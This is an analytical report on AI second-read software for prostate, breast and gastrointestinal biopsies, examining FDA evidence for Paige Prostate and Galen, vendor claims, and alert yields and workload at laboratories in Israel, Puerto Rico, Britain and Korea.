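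Pre-screening would have left pathologists with 589 cores to review, less than a third of the total. It would also have missed cancer in 14 cores, and at least two men with cancer would have received a benign diagnosis. Nine of the 14 cores had bad scans that the software did not detect. A second read avoids this danger because the pathologist has already examined the glass slide.

The other five cancers were on readable scans, and both specialists also missed two of them in the blinded review. One of the two was a foamy gland carcinoma, a type whose cells can look benign, and the other was easier to see on deeper sections. Five cases are a tiny sample, but they are direct evidence that some cancers are hard for both people and software to detect.

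### What the alerts found in Brazil

da Silva and colleagues checked disagreements more thoroughly, by cutting new sections and staining them. Paige Prostate flagged 39 biopsy regions that two pathologists had agreed were benign. One of these disagreements came from a transcription error, 27 were false alarms, and 11 were the cancers or suspicious lesions described earlier. These lesions were very small. Nine were Grade Group 1, the least aggressive grade, and measured 0.2 to 0.4 mm, while the other two were Grade Group 2 and at most 0.7 mm. Men with such small, low-grade cancers often have monitoring rather than immediate treatment, so finding them matters less than the word "missed" suggests.

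Besides atrophy, the false alarms came from ordinary benign tissue (six regions), tissue from the tip of the prostate (three) and adenosis, a benign crowding of small glands (two). One region combined atrophy with tissue from the tip, and another showed post-atrophic hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth. Several of these are known to mimic cancer. A urological specialist who looked at the flagged regions called seven malignant and 18 benign. He deferred judgement on 14 because the suspicious area was too small, the image wasn't sharp enough or he needed stains. A laboratory that acts on such alerts should expect to order a lot of immunohistochemistry.

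The two pathologists also reanalysed the regions with the software's help. Their sensitivity rose from 94% to 97% and their specificity fell from 100% to 98%, changes small enough to be due to chance. With 175 abnormal regions and 404 benign ones, that means they found about five more lesions and newly called about eight benign regions suspicious. They therefore seem to have accepted about five of the 11 correct alerts and eight of the 27 false ones, which would put r near 45% and w near 30%. A study that credited the software with all 11 lesions would overstate the benefit by a factor of two. Extra stains would have caught the wrong revisions, and no patient would have received a false cancer diagnosis.

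The paper's best-known figure, a 65.5% cut in diagnostic time, is based on the assumption that pathologists use the software for pre-screening and skip every region it classifies as benign. The figure does not apply to second reads.

### The FDA's authorisation of Paige Prostate

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021 through its De Novo pathway, which is for new types of low- to moderate-risk device, and set rules for later devices of the same type. Companies must compare pathologists' performance with and without the software on slides that include difficult cases. They don't have to run a trial in a working laboratory, so the evidence submitted for both Paige Prostate and Galen came from archived slides.

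According to the decision summary reproduced by Innolitics, 16 pathologists, 14 of them generalists, read 527 slides in the Paige study. Of these slides, 171 contained cancer, and in about half of those the tumour was no larger than 0.5 mm. The pathologists classified each slide unaided and then immediately again with the software's result. They couldn't order stains, but they could defer the diagnosis, and deferrals counted as positive.

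On average, each pathologist called 18 of the 171 cancer slides benign when reading unaided. After seeing the software's result, they changed 13.3 of these calls, only 2.8 to "cancer" and the rest to "defer". On another 0.75 slides, they changed a correct suspicion of cancer to "benign". Sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%.

On the benign slides, the software led pathologists to call an average of six more suspicious, but also to clear 9.75 that they had first doubted. Specificity therefore rose by 1.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Discordance alerts would not have shown the reassuring results. If pathologists had revised only their benign diagnoses and otherwise behaved the same way, they would have kept a few correct suspicions, and sensitivity would have risen by 7.8 points instead of 7.3. But specificity would have fallen by 1.7 points, leading to more unnecessary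 work-ups.

The benefit varied greatly between pathologists. One generalist's sensitivity rose from 73.1% to 97.1%, while the two urological specialists gained 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points. This fits the Yale result, where specialists had missed little. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* gives similar overall figures for an analysis of 610 biopsies and 18 pathologists, in which sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6%.

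The FDA acknowledged in its announcement that the study had not evaluated the effect on patients' final diagnoses. In its decision summary, it predicted that the benefit per patient would be "substantially lower than 7.3%". In practice, pathologists can order stains when in doubt, and a man with cancer often has it in several cores.

### The clearance of Galen Second Read

The FDA (2025) granted Galen Second Read 510(k) clearance (K241232) on 24 January 2025. For this type of clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case Paige Prostate.

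Paige Prostate is intended for any prostate biopsy slide that the pathologist has reviewed, while Galen is intended only for cases first diagnosed as benign. According to its label, pathologists must not use Galen to rule out cancer.

Ibex submitted two clinical studies. In the first, Galen analysed archived slides from 347 cases initially diagnosed as benign at two American sites and one abroad. For the reference standard, two expert pathologists reviewed each slide independently, and a third settled disagreements. A slide counted as positive if it showed cancer or ASAP, and a case did if at least one of its slides was positive.

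Galen flagged 80.8% of the positive cases. This is close to a direct estimate of s because the original pathologists had missed all of these cases, although they include ASAP and the experts could have missed some positive cases too. Galen's specificity was 91.6% by slide but only 46.9% by case. A false-alert rate of 8.4% per slide was enough to flag 53% of the cases that the experts confirmed as benign.

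The worked example in the previous section assumed that the software would flag 10% of benign cases. If 3% of 1,000 benign diagnoses were wrong, Galen would flag about 24 missed cancers and 515 benign cases at these rates. Pathologists would have to review more than half of their benign diagnoses, and fewer than one alert in 20 would be correct. The FDA summary suggests managing the loss of specificity with extra stains, which is reasonable for one slide but expensive at this volume.

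The second study tested whether pathologists would act on the alerts. Twelve pathologists at four sites read 772 slides, about half of them positive, with three pathologists reading each slide. They read the slides twice, at least two weeks apart, once in the usual way and once with another look at the slides Galen flagged. The table compares the results with those of the Paige study.

| | Paige Prostate | Galen Second Read |
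|---|---|---|
| Result shown after the first read | On every slide | On flagged slides |
| Missed positive slides that pathologists corrected | 74% | 36% |
| Correct benign diagnoses that they wrongly changed | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Change in sensitivity | +7.3 points | +3.5 points |
| Change in specificity | +1.1 points | −3.2 points |

The two studies used different pathologists and different slides, so the table can't show which product is better. Paige's readers could also "correct" a miss just by deferring to the algorithm.

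In the Galen test, pathologists initially missed positive slides in 113 readings and corrected 41 of those readings after an alert. They also wrongly changed 36 of 1,027 correct benign diagnoses, so there was nearly one wrong revision for each correct one. The test had far more missed cancers than a laboratory would normally have. If only 3% of benign diagnoses were wrong, the same rates would produce about 11 correct revisions and 34 wrong ones per 1,000 such diagnoses, before any extra stains.

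The 36% correction rate combines s and r, because a missed slide was corrected only if Galen flagged it and the pathologist accepted the alert. If Galen flagged about 81% of the missed slides, as it did in the first study, the pathologists accepted about 45% of the correct alerts. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different slides, but it is close to the one from Brazil and well below the 80% and 100% in the worked example.

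Individual pathologists responded very differently to the alerts. Two of the 12 made 18 of the 41 correct revisions and 19 of the 36 wrong ones, so they appear to have trusted the alerts more in general. Two others corrected none of the 11 slides they had missed. Only one made several correct revisions and no wrong ones, fixing six of 17 misses and keeping all 93 correct benign diagnoses. An average value of r is therefore a poor guide to what a particular pathologist will do.

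The study also can't show whether pathologists read less carefully when they expect a check. Sensitivity and specificity in the two conditions differ only by the diagnoses that pathologists changed after an alert, so the comparison treats the first read as identical in both. A fairly small loss of care would cancel the benefit. With a 36% correction rate, the earlier formula shows that the benefit disappears if the miss rate on the first read rises from 3% to 4.7%.

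### Where the 13% figure comes from

The "13%" in news reports about the clearance comes from the company. In its February 2025 press release, Ibex Medical Analytics said the studies had identified a 13% rate of missed cancers among consecutive patients initially diagnosed as benign, and cited unpublished data submitted to the FDA. CAP TODAY (2025) repeated this description. Clarke (2025), in *FDA grants 510(k) clearance to AI-powered prostate cancer diagnostic*, instead described it as the share of cancer cases that pathologists had missed, which changes the denominator from all patients initially called benign to all cancer cases.

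Neither version appears in the FDA summary. If the company meant the first study, the denominator would be 347 and 13% would be about 45 patients, but the summary doesn't include the number of the 347 who had cancer. That number can't be worked out from the confidence intervals either. If they are ordinary binomial intervals, they imply about 42 positive slides but about 130 positive cases, which is impossible because every positive case needs at least one positive slide.

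The summary does give both numbers for the second study. Pathologists reading unaided missed 113 of 1,187 positive readings, or 9.5%, and after the alerts they still missed 72, or 6.1%. This is the kind of rate Clarke described, but the slides were chosen so that about half were positive. Clarke also supported the clearance with accuracy figures from a separate 2020 validation study by Pantanowitz and colleagues.

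A 13% miss rate among benign diagnoses would be more than three times the upper end of the 1% to 4% range that da Silva and colleagues cite for prostate biopsies. Counting ASAP as a miss could explain part of the difference. Without the numerator, 13% is not a sound basis for predicting how many cancers a second read would find in a given laboratory.

The press release also gives a positive predictive value of 99.6%. This figure refers to the accuracy of the heatmap, but it is easy to misread as the share of alerts that are correct. The release omits the specificity of 46.9% by case.

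### Later clearances

Ibex now sells Galen Second Read in the US as Ibex Prostate Detect. In May 2026, *FDA Product Code QPN* still listed only that product and Paige Prostate in the FDA's category for this type of software. Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) lists two newer De Novo authorisations in pathology, Hologic's Genius Cervical AI in 2024 and ArteraAI Prostate in 2025, but each created a separate category.

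In August 2026, the FDA cleared software that addresses the scanning failures Yale found. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* (2026) describes it as AI-assisted software for checking image quality, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record identifies it as Aperio iQC DX. It doesn't look for missed cancer, but a laboratory could use it to find blurred slides and rescan them before a second read.

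## Prostate and breast laboratories that use second-read alerts

Records from laboratories that use second reads show how pathologists respond to alerts about current patients, which tests on archived slides do not. Maccabi in Israel and CorePlus in Puerto Rico have published such records, and both use versions of Ibex's Galen software. The records show how many alerts the software raised and how many diagnoses changed afterwards. Neither laboratory had a comparison group, so the records do not show how the same pathologists would have diagnosed the same cases without the software.

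### Prostate biopsies at Maccabi

Maccabi first tried the software on 80 old prostate biopsies that its pathologists had called benign. The software found two missed cancers, both small and low-grade, and extra stains confirmed them. Health records showed that two years after the original biopsy, both men were diagnosed with higher-grade cancer and had their prostates removed. An earlier diagnosis might have led to closer monitoring, though the higher-grade cancer could have been a separate tumour that the first biopsy did not sample. Samples of 26 and 30 biopsies called benign, from two other institutions, each contained one missed cancer.

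In March 2018 Maccabi began running the software on every new prostate biopsy, about 700 a year. According to DOTmed, during this pilot the software flagged a biopsy that a pathologist had called benign earlier the same day, and staff who looked again confirmed a low-grade cancer.

Liron Pantanowitz, then a pathologist at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, and colleagues published fuller results in 2020. Ibex sponsored the study (HealthExec, *Prostate algorithm may be ready for routine clinical practice*) and disclosed that Pantanowitz was on its advisory board (Ibex, 2020). The team trained the algorithm on patches from 549 Maccabi slides and validated it on 100 consecutive cases from Pittsburgh, whose laboratory used a different make of scanner. Sensitivity for cancer was 98.5% and specificity was 97.3%. The AUC was 0.991 for detecting cancer but 0.941 for separating low-grade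 from high-grade disease.

CAP Today's *An AI algorithm for prostate cancer diagnosis in whole slide images* (2021), a summary in a column that Pantanowitz co-edits, reports less impressive results from routine use. The software checked 941 Maccabi cases (11,429 slides) and raised 560 cancer alerts and 90 alerts for a possible Gleason score of 7 or more. Pathologists ordered more sections or stains after 51 of the cancer alerts (9%) and asked for a third opinion after two of those. According to the review *Digital Pathology*, this extra work revealed one cancer that the pathologist had missed, possibly the same one that the pilot found.

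One of the 560 alerts changed a diagnosis, a yield of about 0.2%. The alerts almost certainly refer to slides, not cases, because Maccabi's pathologists call about 60% of prostate biopsies benign. The software therefore checked roughly 565 benign cases, and it is unlikely to have flagged nearly all of them.

If the pathologists had missed cancers as often as in the 80 archived biopsies, those 565 cases would have contained about 14 missed cancers. The second read found one. Luck may explain part of the gap, because two misses in 80 biopsies give only a very rough estimate of the miss rate. The pathologists may also have read more carefully once they knew about the check. Or they may have dismissed correct alerts, since they resolved 91% of the cancer alerts without ordering new sections or stains. The published counts fit any of these explanations.

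### Breast biopsies at Maccabi

Maccabi added a breast algorithm in December 2019. It scores 51 kinds of tissue feature, from invasive cancer to blood vessels, and combines the relevant ones into one score for invasive cancer and another for in situ disease. The in situ score covers both DCIS and atypical ductal hyperplasia (ADH), an abnormal growth that can look like low-grade DCIS. ADH is not cancer, but it raises a woman's risk of developing cancer later.

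Sandbank and colleagues report that from March 2020 to June 2021 the software checked 5,954 cases, 4,485 of them benign. Maccabi had set the thresholds to flag about 5% of the relevant slides.

| Alert | Pathologist's diagnosis | Slides flagged | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | Benign | 363 (4.2%) | 272 |
| Invasive cancer | DCIS or ADH | 136 (15.1%) | 81 |
| In situ disease | Benign | 333 (3.8%) | 237 |

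The software flagged between 6% and 11% of benign cases. The exact share is unclear because one case could raise both kinds of alert. It flagged a far larger share of slides from cases with in situ disease. Those biopsies already contain abnormal cells, and the software has to determine whether any have broken out of the duct.

Three quarters of the alerts required no change to the diagnosis. Pathologists attributed 26% of all alerts to necrosis (mostly dead fat), 23% to changes resembling a fibroadenoma (a common benign lump), 11% to benign overgrowth and 15% to other causes such as skin, bleeding or plasma cells. The other 25% led to extra sections or stains, and 2% of those to a third opinion. Pathologists ordered extra work about 208 times in 16 months if the percentages refer to flagged slides, or closer to 150 times if they refer to flagged cases.

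The 25% were alerts that needed more work, not changed diagnoses. Sandbank and colleagues say that "several" misdiagnosed cases led to amended reports and describe four, but they don't give a total, so nobody can calculate the alert yield. It could be below 1% if the four were nearly all of them, and it can't be above 25%.

The four cases are informative, though:

- A 30-year-old woman's biopsy showed high-grade DCIS, and the pathologist suspected microinvasion, meaning a spread of no more than a millimetre beyond the duct. After the alert, the pathologist found several areas of invasive cancer. These tested strongly positive for HER2, a protein that determines which drugs are likely to work.
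- A 39-year-old woman had a diagnosis of DCIS with microinvasion, and cancer in a lymph node. The pathologist revised this to invasive carcinoma more than a millimetre across.
- Two biopsies that pathologists had called benign turned out, after deeper sections and stains, to contain ADH.

None of these revisions changed a benign diagnosis to cancer. Both women with invasive cancer already had a serious diagnosis, and in both cases the pathologist had at least suspected invasion. Measuring the invasion correctly can still change treatment, as it probably did for the 30-year-old. The value of the two ADH revisions is harder to judge because pathologists often disagree about ADH. Sandbank and colleagues cite a study in which agreement on DCIS and atypia fell as low as 48%, and they list ADH among the classes their own model most often misclassified. A second pathologist might have restored the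 original diagnosis in either case.

The paper's archived validation set provides better evidence that the algorithm can catch a missed breast cancer. For each of four invasive cancers, one of the two study pathologists had called the biopsy benign, and the algorithm flagged all four. The original pathologist had also missed one of them, because the only sign was a few tumour cells in a vessel at the edge of the tissue. This result is encouraging, but with only four cases, the true detection rate for cancers that pathologists miss could still be only about 40%.

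In routine use, the algorithm's sensitivity for invasive cancer was 98.1%, measured against the signed-out reports. This figure seems to come from only part of the deployment period, because the confidence interval is as wide as expected for about 260 cancers, and the deployment included 1,238.

Sandbank and colleagues argue that an alert should not count as a false positive when it leaves the diagnosis unchanged, since it replaces a random recheck. This is a reasonable way to budget for the work. But an alert marks a spot on the slide as possible cancer, which a random recheck doesn't do, so it is more likely to lead a pathologist to change a correct diagnosis.

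### Three years of prostate alerts at CorePlus

CorePlus is an independent laboratory in Carolina, Puerto Rico, where prostate cancer kills more men than any other cancer. *Validation and three years of clinical experience in using an artificial intelligence* (Santa-Rosario, Gustafson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the laboratory tested Galen on 101 of its own cases before adopting it. The software flagged 17 slides from 12 benign cases. All 17 turned out to be benign, and most showed atrophy, inflammation, normal glands or seminal vesicle tissue. The software also raised grade alerts on 18 slides from eight low-grade cancers, and pathologists upgraded two of those cancers from Grade Group 1 to 2.

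Between June 2020 and May 2023 the software checked 9,267 prostate cases. It flagged only 5.7% of the slides from cases that pathologists had called benign, but the flagged slides came from 39.5% of those cases. The table shows the cases by year.

| | June 2020–May 2021 | June 2021–May 2022 | June 2022–May 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases called benign | 1,558 | 1,428 | 1,399 | 4,385 |
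| Flagged for cancer | 656 (42.1%) | 528 (37.0%) | 549 (39.2%) | 1,733 (39.5%) |
| Diagnosis revised | 56 (3.6%) | 47 (3.3%) | 33 (2.4%) | 136 (3.1%) |
| Alert yield | 8.5% | 8.9% | 6.0% | 7.8% |

Benign cases had 13 slides on average. If false alarms had occurred independently on each slide, the software would have flagged about 53% of the cases. It flagged fewer, so here too the false alarms clustered in certain patients. In one of the studies Ibex submitted to the FDA, Galen Second Read flagged more than half of the benign cases.

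The paper reports 128 revised diagnoses in the text but 136 in the results table. The 128 is probably a mistake, because the yearly figures add up to 136 and only 136 produces the 1.5% that Santa-Rosario and colleagues calculate from the total. The difference has little effect on the alert yield, which is 7.4% with 128 and 7.8% with 136. Either way, pathologists looked at about 13 flagged cases for each one they revised.

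CorePlus's alerts led to a revision much more often than Maccabi's, even when counted by slide (155 of 3,239 alerts, or 4.8%). Four general pathologists with 60 years' combined experience supplied the diagnoses for CorePlus's validation. If generalists also read the routine cases, they may have missed more than Maccabi's pathologists did and been more willing to accept an alert.

Santa-Rosario and colleagues don't report what the 136 benign diagnoses were changed to, or the size or grade of the cancers. Some diagnoses may have been changed to ASAP rather than cancer. If the cancers resembled the tiny, mostly low-grade lesions that Paige Prostate found in Brazil, some of the men might have been better off not knowing. Santa-Rosario and colleagues acknowledge this risk of overdiagnosis and call for studies of patient outcomes.

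The software also checked the grade of 1,984 cases that pathologists had reported as Grade Group 1 or ASAP. It raised an alert on 380 of them (19.2%), and pathologists changed 24 of those (6.3%). A move to Grade Group 2 can make a patient who would have been monitored a candidate for treatment. The grade changes may be less certain than the cancer revisions. In CorePlus's validation, every slide that the pathologists upgraded had less than 5% of the more aggressive pattern, and two pathologists can easily disagree about so small an amount.

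### What "AI Impact" measures

CorePlus has trademarked the term "AI Impact" for the share of all cases in which an alert led the pathologist to change the diagnosis before sign-out. This share was 1.5% for cancer alerts and 0.26% for grade alerts, or 1.8% in total. Santa-Rosario, CorePlus's chief medical officer, and Mariano de Socarraz, its chief executive and a co-author, both own shares in Ibex. They published the 39.5% alert rate, which doesn't make the product look good, but they interpret AI Impact too generously.

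They write that alerts reduced the group's false-negative rate by the amount of the AI Impact. But AI Impact is a share of all cases, including the half in which the pathologist had already found something. The revisions come to 3.1% of benign diagnoses and 2.7% of the cases in which either the pathologist or the alert found disease. Both figures are well below those in Ibex's publicity. Its 2020 release put missed cancers at "up to 12%" of cancer cases, and its release on the FDA clearance gave 13% of benign diagnoses. The 13% could hold at CorePlus only if the second read corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed cases.

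AI Impact also counts every change as an improvement, though no independent specialist checked whether the 136 revisions were correct. Most probably were, because a pathologist who finds a suspicious gland after an alert will usually order a stain before diagnosing cancer, but the paper doesn't report how many of the revised cases were stained.

AI Impact ranged from 0.75% to 3.5% between pathologists. If nearly all the changes came from cancer alerts and each pathologist called about half of their cases benign, the pathologist with the highest figure revised roughly 7% of their benign diagnoses and the one with the lowest revised between 1% and 2%. Santa-Rosario and colleagues take this as evidence that some pathologists miss more than others and that the software reduces the differences. They may be right, but a pathologist can have a low AI Impact either because they miss few cancers or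 because they dismiss the alerts that catch them. These explanations could be distinguished in Ibex's 12-pathologist study for the FDA because every slide had a reference diagnosis. CorePlus had no reference diagnoses, and its pathologists were reading different patients' biopsies.

The share of benign diagnoses revised fell from 3.6% in the first year to 2.4% in the third, but this fall is ambiguous in the same way. Its statistical significance is borderline. If the fall is real, the alerts may have taught the pathologists what they had been missing, or the pathologists may have begun to dismiss alerts too quickly after hundreds of false alarms. Changes in staff, patients or software could also have contributed.

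The stable alert rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because most alerts were false and would have appeared anyway. A specialist could find out by rereading a sample of the roughly 1,600 cases in which a CorePlus pathologist rejected the alert. If missed cancers became more common in these cases from year to year, the pathologists were getting careless, but if missed cancers stayed rare, the pathologists had probably improved.

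The number of corrections loosely limits how many correct alerts the pathologists could have rejected. In that FDA study, readers corrected about 36% of the slides they had missed. If the pathologists had corrected only that share of their missed cases, 136 corrections would mean that they had originally missed disease in about 8.5% of the biopsies they called benign. That is twice the top of the range that da Silva and colleagues cite, though within the 1% to 10% that Santa-Rosario and colleagues cite. The pathologists probably accepted a larger share of correct alerts than the study's readers did, because they could order stains for real patients and had more at stake.

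### When the pathologist saw the result

Second-read figures show what pathologists miss on their own only if the pathologists reached a diagnosis before seeing the algorithm's result. Santa-Rosario and colleagues describe the order in two ways. In their methods section, Galen analyses the scans first, "followed by manual review by a pathologist". In their results section, the pathologist reviews the case first and the algorithm afterwards. These accounts could both be true if the software finished early and CorePlus kept its results hidden, and the paper's count of alerts on "benign" cases does require that a pathologist had already made a benign diagnosis. But they never say that the results were hidden. If a pathologist could see them early, the count would omit some cancers the pathologist would have missed alone, because the pathologist would have found them with the algorithm's help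 and never called the case benign.

The assigned pathologist resolved each alert before sign-out and occasionally asked a colleague. The timing at Maccabi is less clear. *Digital Pathology* places the prostate check before final sign-out. For breast biopsies, Sandbank and colleagues write that alerts usually had little effect on the time of sign-out, which suggests the check came before it. But they also write that alerts led to amended sign-out reports, which suggests the check came afterwards.

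### The cases that raised no alert

At CorePlus, 2,652 cases diagnosed as benign raised no alert. Santa-Rosario and colleagues report no rereading of those slides and no check on whether the men later turned out to have cancer, so the number of cancers missed by both the pathologist and the software is unknown. If Galen flagged about 81% of the cancers that pathologists missed, as it did in Ibex's archived cases for the FDA, and pathologists accepted every correct alert, then both missed cancer in roughly 32 men. The estimate would be higher if pathologists rejected some correct alerts, because that would mean they had initially missed more cancers.

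CorePlus's validation provides little reassurance that the software will catch cancers pathologists overlook. The software missed nine of the 230 cancer slides, including one from a Grade Group 4 cancer, but it missed no cases because it found cancer on another slide from each of those patients. Pathologists had already diagnosed these cancers, however, and a cancer they overlook may be on only one slide.

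Sandbank and colleagues don't follow up their unflagged breast cases either, though Maccabi is well placed to do so. It is a health provider as well as a laboratory, and in its prostate pilot it used patient records to learn what happened to the two men with missed cancers. It could search the same records for every patient whose biopsy raised no alert but who was later diagnosed with cancer, then ask a specialist to reread the original slides. The rereading would be essential because a cancer found two years later might be new or might have been outside the tissue the needle removed.

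### How much extra work the alerts created

Ibex's 2020 release described the effect on pathologists' workload as "negligible". Sandbank and colleagues put it at about 1% of the pathologists' time but don't explain how they arrived at this. One per cent of the time spent on 5,954 cases is enough to read about 60, and the software flagged between 353 and 590, so an alert would have to take between a tenth and a sixth as long as a normal case. That is plausible when the pathologist opens the slide, sees dead fat and closes it again, but less so for the quarter of alerts that led to new sections or stains, which a technician has to prepare and the pathologist has to read.

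Santa-Rosario and colleagues didn't measure review time or count the extra stains. Over three years their pathologists received cancer or grade alerts on 3,802 slides. Resolving these would have taken about 63 hours at one minute per slide, or 317 hours at five minutes. With 160 changed diagnoses, that is between 24 minutes and two hours of a pathologist's time per change, not counting stains. Many laboratories would probably spend that much time to find a missed cancer, but they might be less willing to do so for a lesion that needs only monitoring.

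Besides staff time, a second read can add scanning costs. *Digital Pathology* points out that a laboratory that still diagnoses from glass slides has to pay for scanning on top of its existing work. The laboratory can reduce its costs only if pathologists also diagnose from the scans. CorePlus was already a digital laboratory, which may be one reason it could scan every prostate biopsy for three years.

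### Why CorePlus added a concurrent read

In October 2023, five months after the period the paper covers, Ibex (2023) announced that CorePlus's pathologists were using Galen during the primary diagnosis, which makes it a concurrent read. Santa-Rosario said in the release that this let them work more efficiently and helped reduce turnaround time as demand grew. Santa-Rosario and colleagues write that the software now also helps with Gleason grading, finds cancer growing around nerves and measures tumours.

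CorePlus wanted to save time, and a second read can't save any unless it replaces a check by a person. None of its reasons was that the second read had failed to catch cancers. But neither the release nor the paper measures how much time the concurrent read saves, or whether pathologists find as many cancers as before. The release reported more than 150 corrected diagnoses, but CorePlus gave no updated number when it announced in March 2026 that it had passed 250,000 AI analyses. By then it had extended the software to tissue from transurethral resections, operations that remove part of the prostate through the urethra and produce a lot of tissue with little cancer in it.

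Both outside hospitals that helped validate Ibex's algorithms have also moved toward using them for primary diagnosis. *United States & Canadian Academy of Pathology*, Ibex's programme for a March 2026 conference, lists a study of primary diagnosis with the breast software at the Institut Curie in Paris and a talk on primary diagnosis with the prostate software in Pittsburgh. This is a vendor's programme rather than a survey of laboratories, and Ibex has an interest in promoting more extensive use of its product.

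CorePlus still checks work after the fact. MedTech Spectrum's *CorePlus Puerto Rico Publishes Groundbreaking Study on 100% Quality Control* describes a system from another company, Techcyte, that flags atypical cells on cervical smears so that every specimen gets a secondary review. Laboratories usually recheck only a random sample.

### Replacing the second pathologist in Britain

At Maccabi and CorePlus, the software checked benign diagnoses in addition to any existing human review. In DEBORAH, a trial at five British centres, Ibex's breast algorithm replaced a human reader. Two pathologists had previously reported every breast biopsy at one of the centres, North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust, according to Bailey (2026), a pathologist there. The trial began in July 2024 with three months of staged reads, in which one pathologist examined the scans, wrote a report and then compared it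 with the algorithm's findings. A second pathologist became involved only if the report and the findings disagreed. For the next nine months the algorithm read first and ordered stains before the pathologist opened the case.

Software that replaces the second pathologist has to find at least as much as that pathologist did, whereas software added as an extra check is useful if it finds anything at all. Errors missed by both the first pathologist and the algorithm also become more serious, because a second pathologist no longer examines the case when the two agree.

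Bailey reports that the algorithm reviewed 9,143 biopsies over the whole trial and separated benign from malignant with 100% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity. He doesn't describe the reference standard. If it was the final report, the 100% sensitivity doesn't rule out cancers that both the pathologist and the algorithm missed. He says very few cases needed arbitration but doesn't say how many, or how many diagnoses changed.

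The savings Bailey describes are also hard to attribute to the second read. His trust used 79% fewer stains on benign biopsies and 11% fewer overall, and saved about £12,000. It kept its turnaround time at six days while its workload rose by 16%. The saving on stains probably came mostly from the nine months in which the algorithm ordered them in advance, because in the first three months the pathologist wrote a report before consulting it. The trial team is still analysing the health economics and the patients' views for publication. To judge the first three months, readers will need to know how often the second pathologist used to correct the first, and how often the algorithm did so instead.

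## Next-day checking of stomach and bowel biopsies in Korea

The Seegene Medical Foundation in Seoul diagnoses biopsies for about 400 clinics and hospitals across Korea. Stomach and bowel biopsies make up 85.6% of its tissue tests. From 15 September to 14 December 2021, Ko and colleagues ran a trial there in which software checked almost every stomach and bowel biopsy that four pathologists signed out. The check came after sign-out, so it couldn't delay a report or stop a wrong one from going out. A pathologist had to notice any mistake and correct the report before the patient's doctor acted on it.

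### Why the check came last

Ko and colleagues held back the algorithm's result because they worried about over-reliance and legal disputes and wanted to keep the laboratory's microscope routine. An augmented reality microscope, which overlays an algorithm's findings on the view through the eyepiece, would have preserved that routine while showing the result early. They decided against it partly because it analyses only the tissue in view, so it can't catch a piece the pathologist never looks at. Nobody had published work on one or sold one for stomach and bowel biopsies either.

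But they don't oppose early use of AI in principle. They expect pathologists eventually to diagnose everything from scans, and suggest that their models might then work better as a screening tool, with which the laboratory could close negative cases without a pathologist looking at them. This would give the software far more responsibility than showing its result first, and is hard to reconcile with their warnings about dependence and liability.

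### How a written diagnosis becomes a class

Seegene's pathologists receive slides in order of receipt number, with stomach and bowel mixed. After sign-out, staff scan the slides, and the software uses each slide's number to find the report. A word such as "stomach" or "colon" in the heading determines which of two algorithms analyses the image. The software then searches the written diagnosis for keywords, starting with the most serious class, and stops at the first match.

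| Class | Some of the keywords |
|---|---|
| Malignant | carcinoma, lymphoma, high, grade uncertain, favor neoplastic |
| Uncategorised | neuroendocrine, carcinoid |
| Dysplasia | dysplasia, adenoma, low, undetermined significance |
| Negative | anything else |

A report of "Tubulovillous adenoma, low to focal high grade dysplasia" counts as malignant because the software searches for "high" before "adenoma" or "low". Sessile serrated adenoma, a type of bowel polyp, counts as negative even though its name contains "adenoma".

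"Malignant" here includes high-grade dysplasia, the most abnormal growth short of cancer. Ko and colleagues had put high-grade dysplasia in the dysplasia class when they trained the algorithms, then moved it to the malignant class for the trial. This guaranteed some pointless disagreements, since even an algorithm that reproduced its training labels perfectly would differ from the pathologist on these slides. The algorithms put 16 of the 46 slides with high-grade dysplasia in the dysplasia class.

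When a biopsy is doubtful, the laboratory often cuts more sections from the same block of tissue. The algorithm classifies each slide separately, and the software keeps the most serious result because a lesion may appear in only one section and the check is meant to find misses. In an example from the paper, the algorithm classifies four slides as dysplasia, dysplasia, malignant and negative, so the final class is malignant. If the pathologist had reported a low-grade adenoma, the software would record a disagreement. It would not have done so if it used the most common result, dysplasia. However, every extra section adds another chance of a false alarm, and doubtful cases have the most sections.

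Pathologists review the results in a list with the disagreements at the top. They can scroll down to see the algorithm's class for slides on which it agreed with the pathologist. This makes the system a little closer to a staged read than a pure discordance alert would be.

### Three months of results

The four pathologists signed out 26,133 slides from 12,734 patients. Staff couldn't get a usable scan of 53 of them, even after two or three attempts, which left 26,080 for the algorithms to check. Ko and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 90.3%, leaving out 16 slides with neuroendocrine tumours. That implies 2,531 disagreements. Applying the keyword rules to the diagnoses listed in the paper gives the same total, broken down as follows (individual cells may be off by a few slides):

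| Pathologist's class | Algorithm: malignant | Algorithm: dysplasia | Algorithm: negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 122 | 20 | 1 |
| Dysplasia | 107 | 3,934 | 564 |
| Negative | 559 | 1,280 | 19,477 |

The algorithm gave the more serious class in 1,946 of the disagreements, or 77%. Inflammation caused many of the false alarms. The bowel algorithm classified 19% of slides with active inflammation as malignant, compared with about 1% of those with inactive inflammation. Dark staining and knife marks also caused false alarms in the stomach algorithm. The pathologist gave the more serious class in the other 585 disagreements, of which 542 were bowel slides with low-grade dysplasia that the algorithm classified as negative.

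Pathologists reviewed 814 slides and corrected eight diagnoses, in seven patients. On average, they recognised the problem within 1.2 days and revised the diagnosis within 3.4 days. Ko and colleagues say the pathologists made every correction before the patient received the report from their doctor.

In the previous 33 months, the laboratory's pathologists had reread 5,209 randomly chosen slides as part of their monthly review. They disagreed with the original diagnosis on 18, but 16 of the differences were mild and none led to a revised report. The laboratory did revise 11 diagnoses in that period, six after a doctor questioned the result and five after new copies of the slides revealed lesions. Those revisions took 40.2 days on average.

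During the trial, pathologists reading new biopsies looked back at the same patients' earlier biopsies and found four lesions that had been missed 6 to 16 months before. The patients' doctors said it was too late to revise the original reports.

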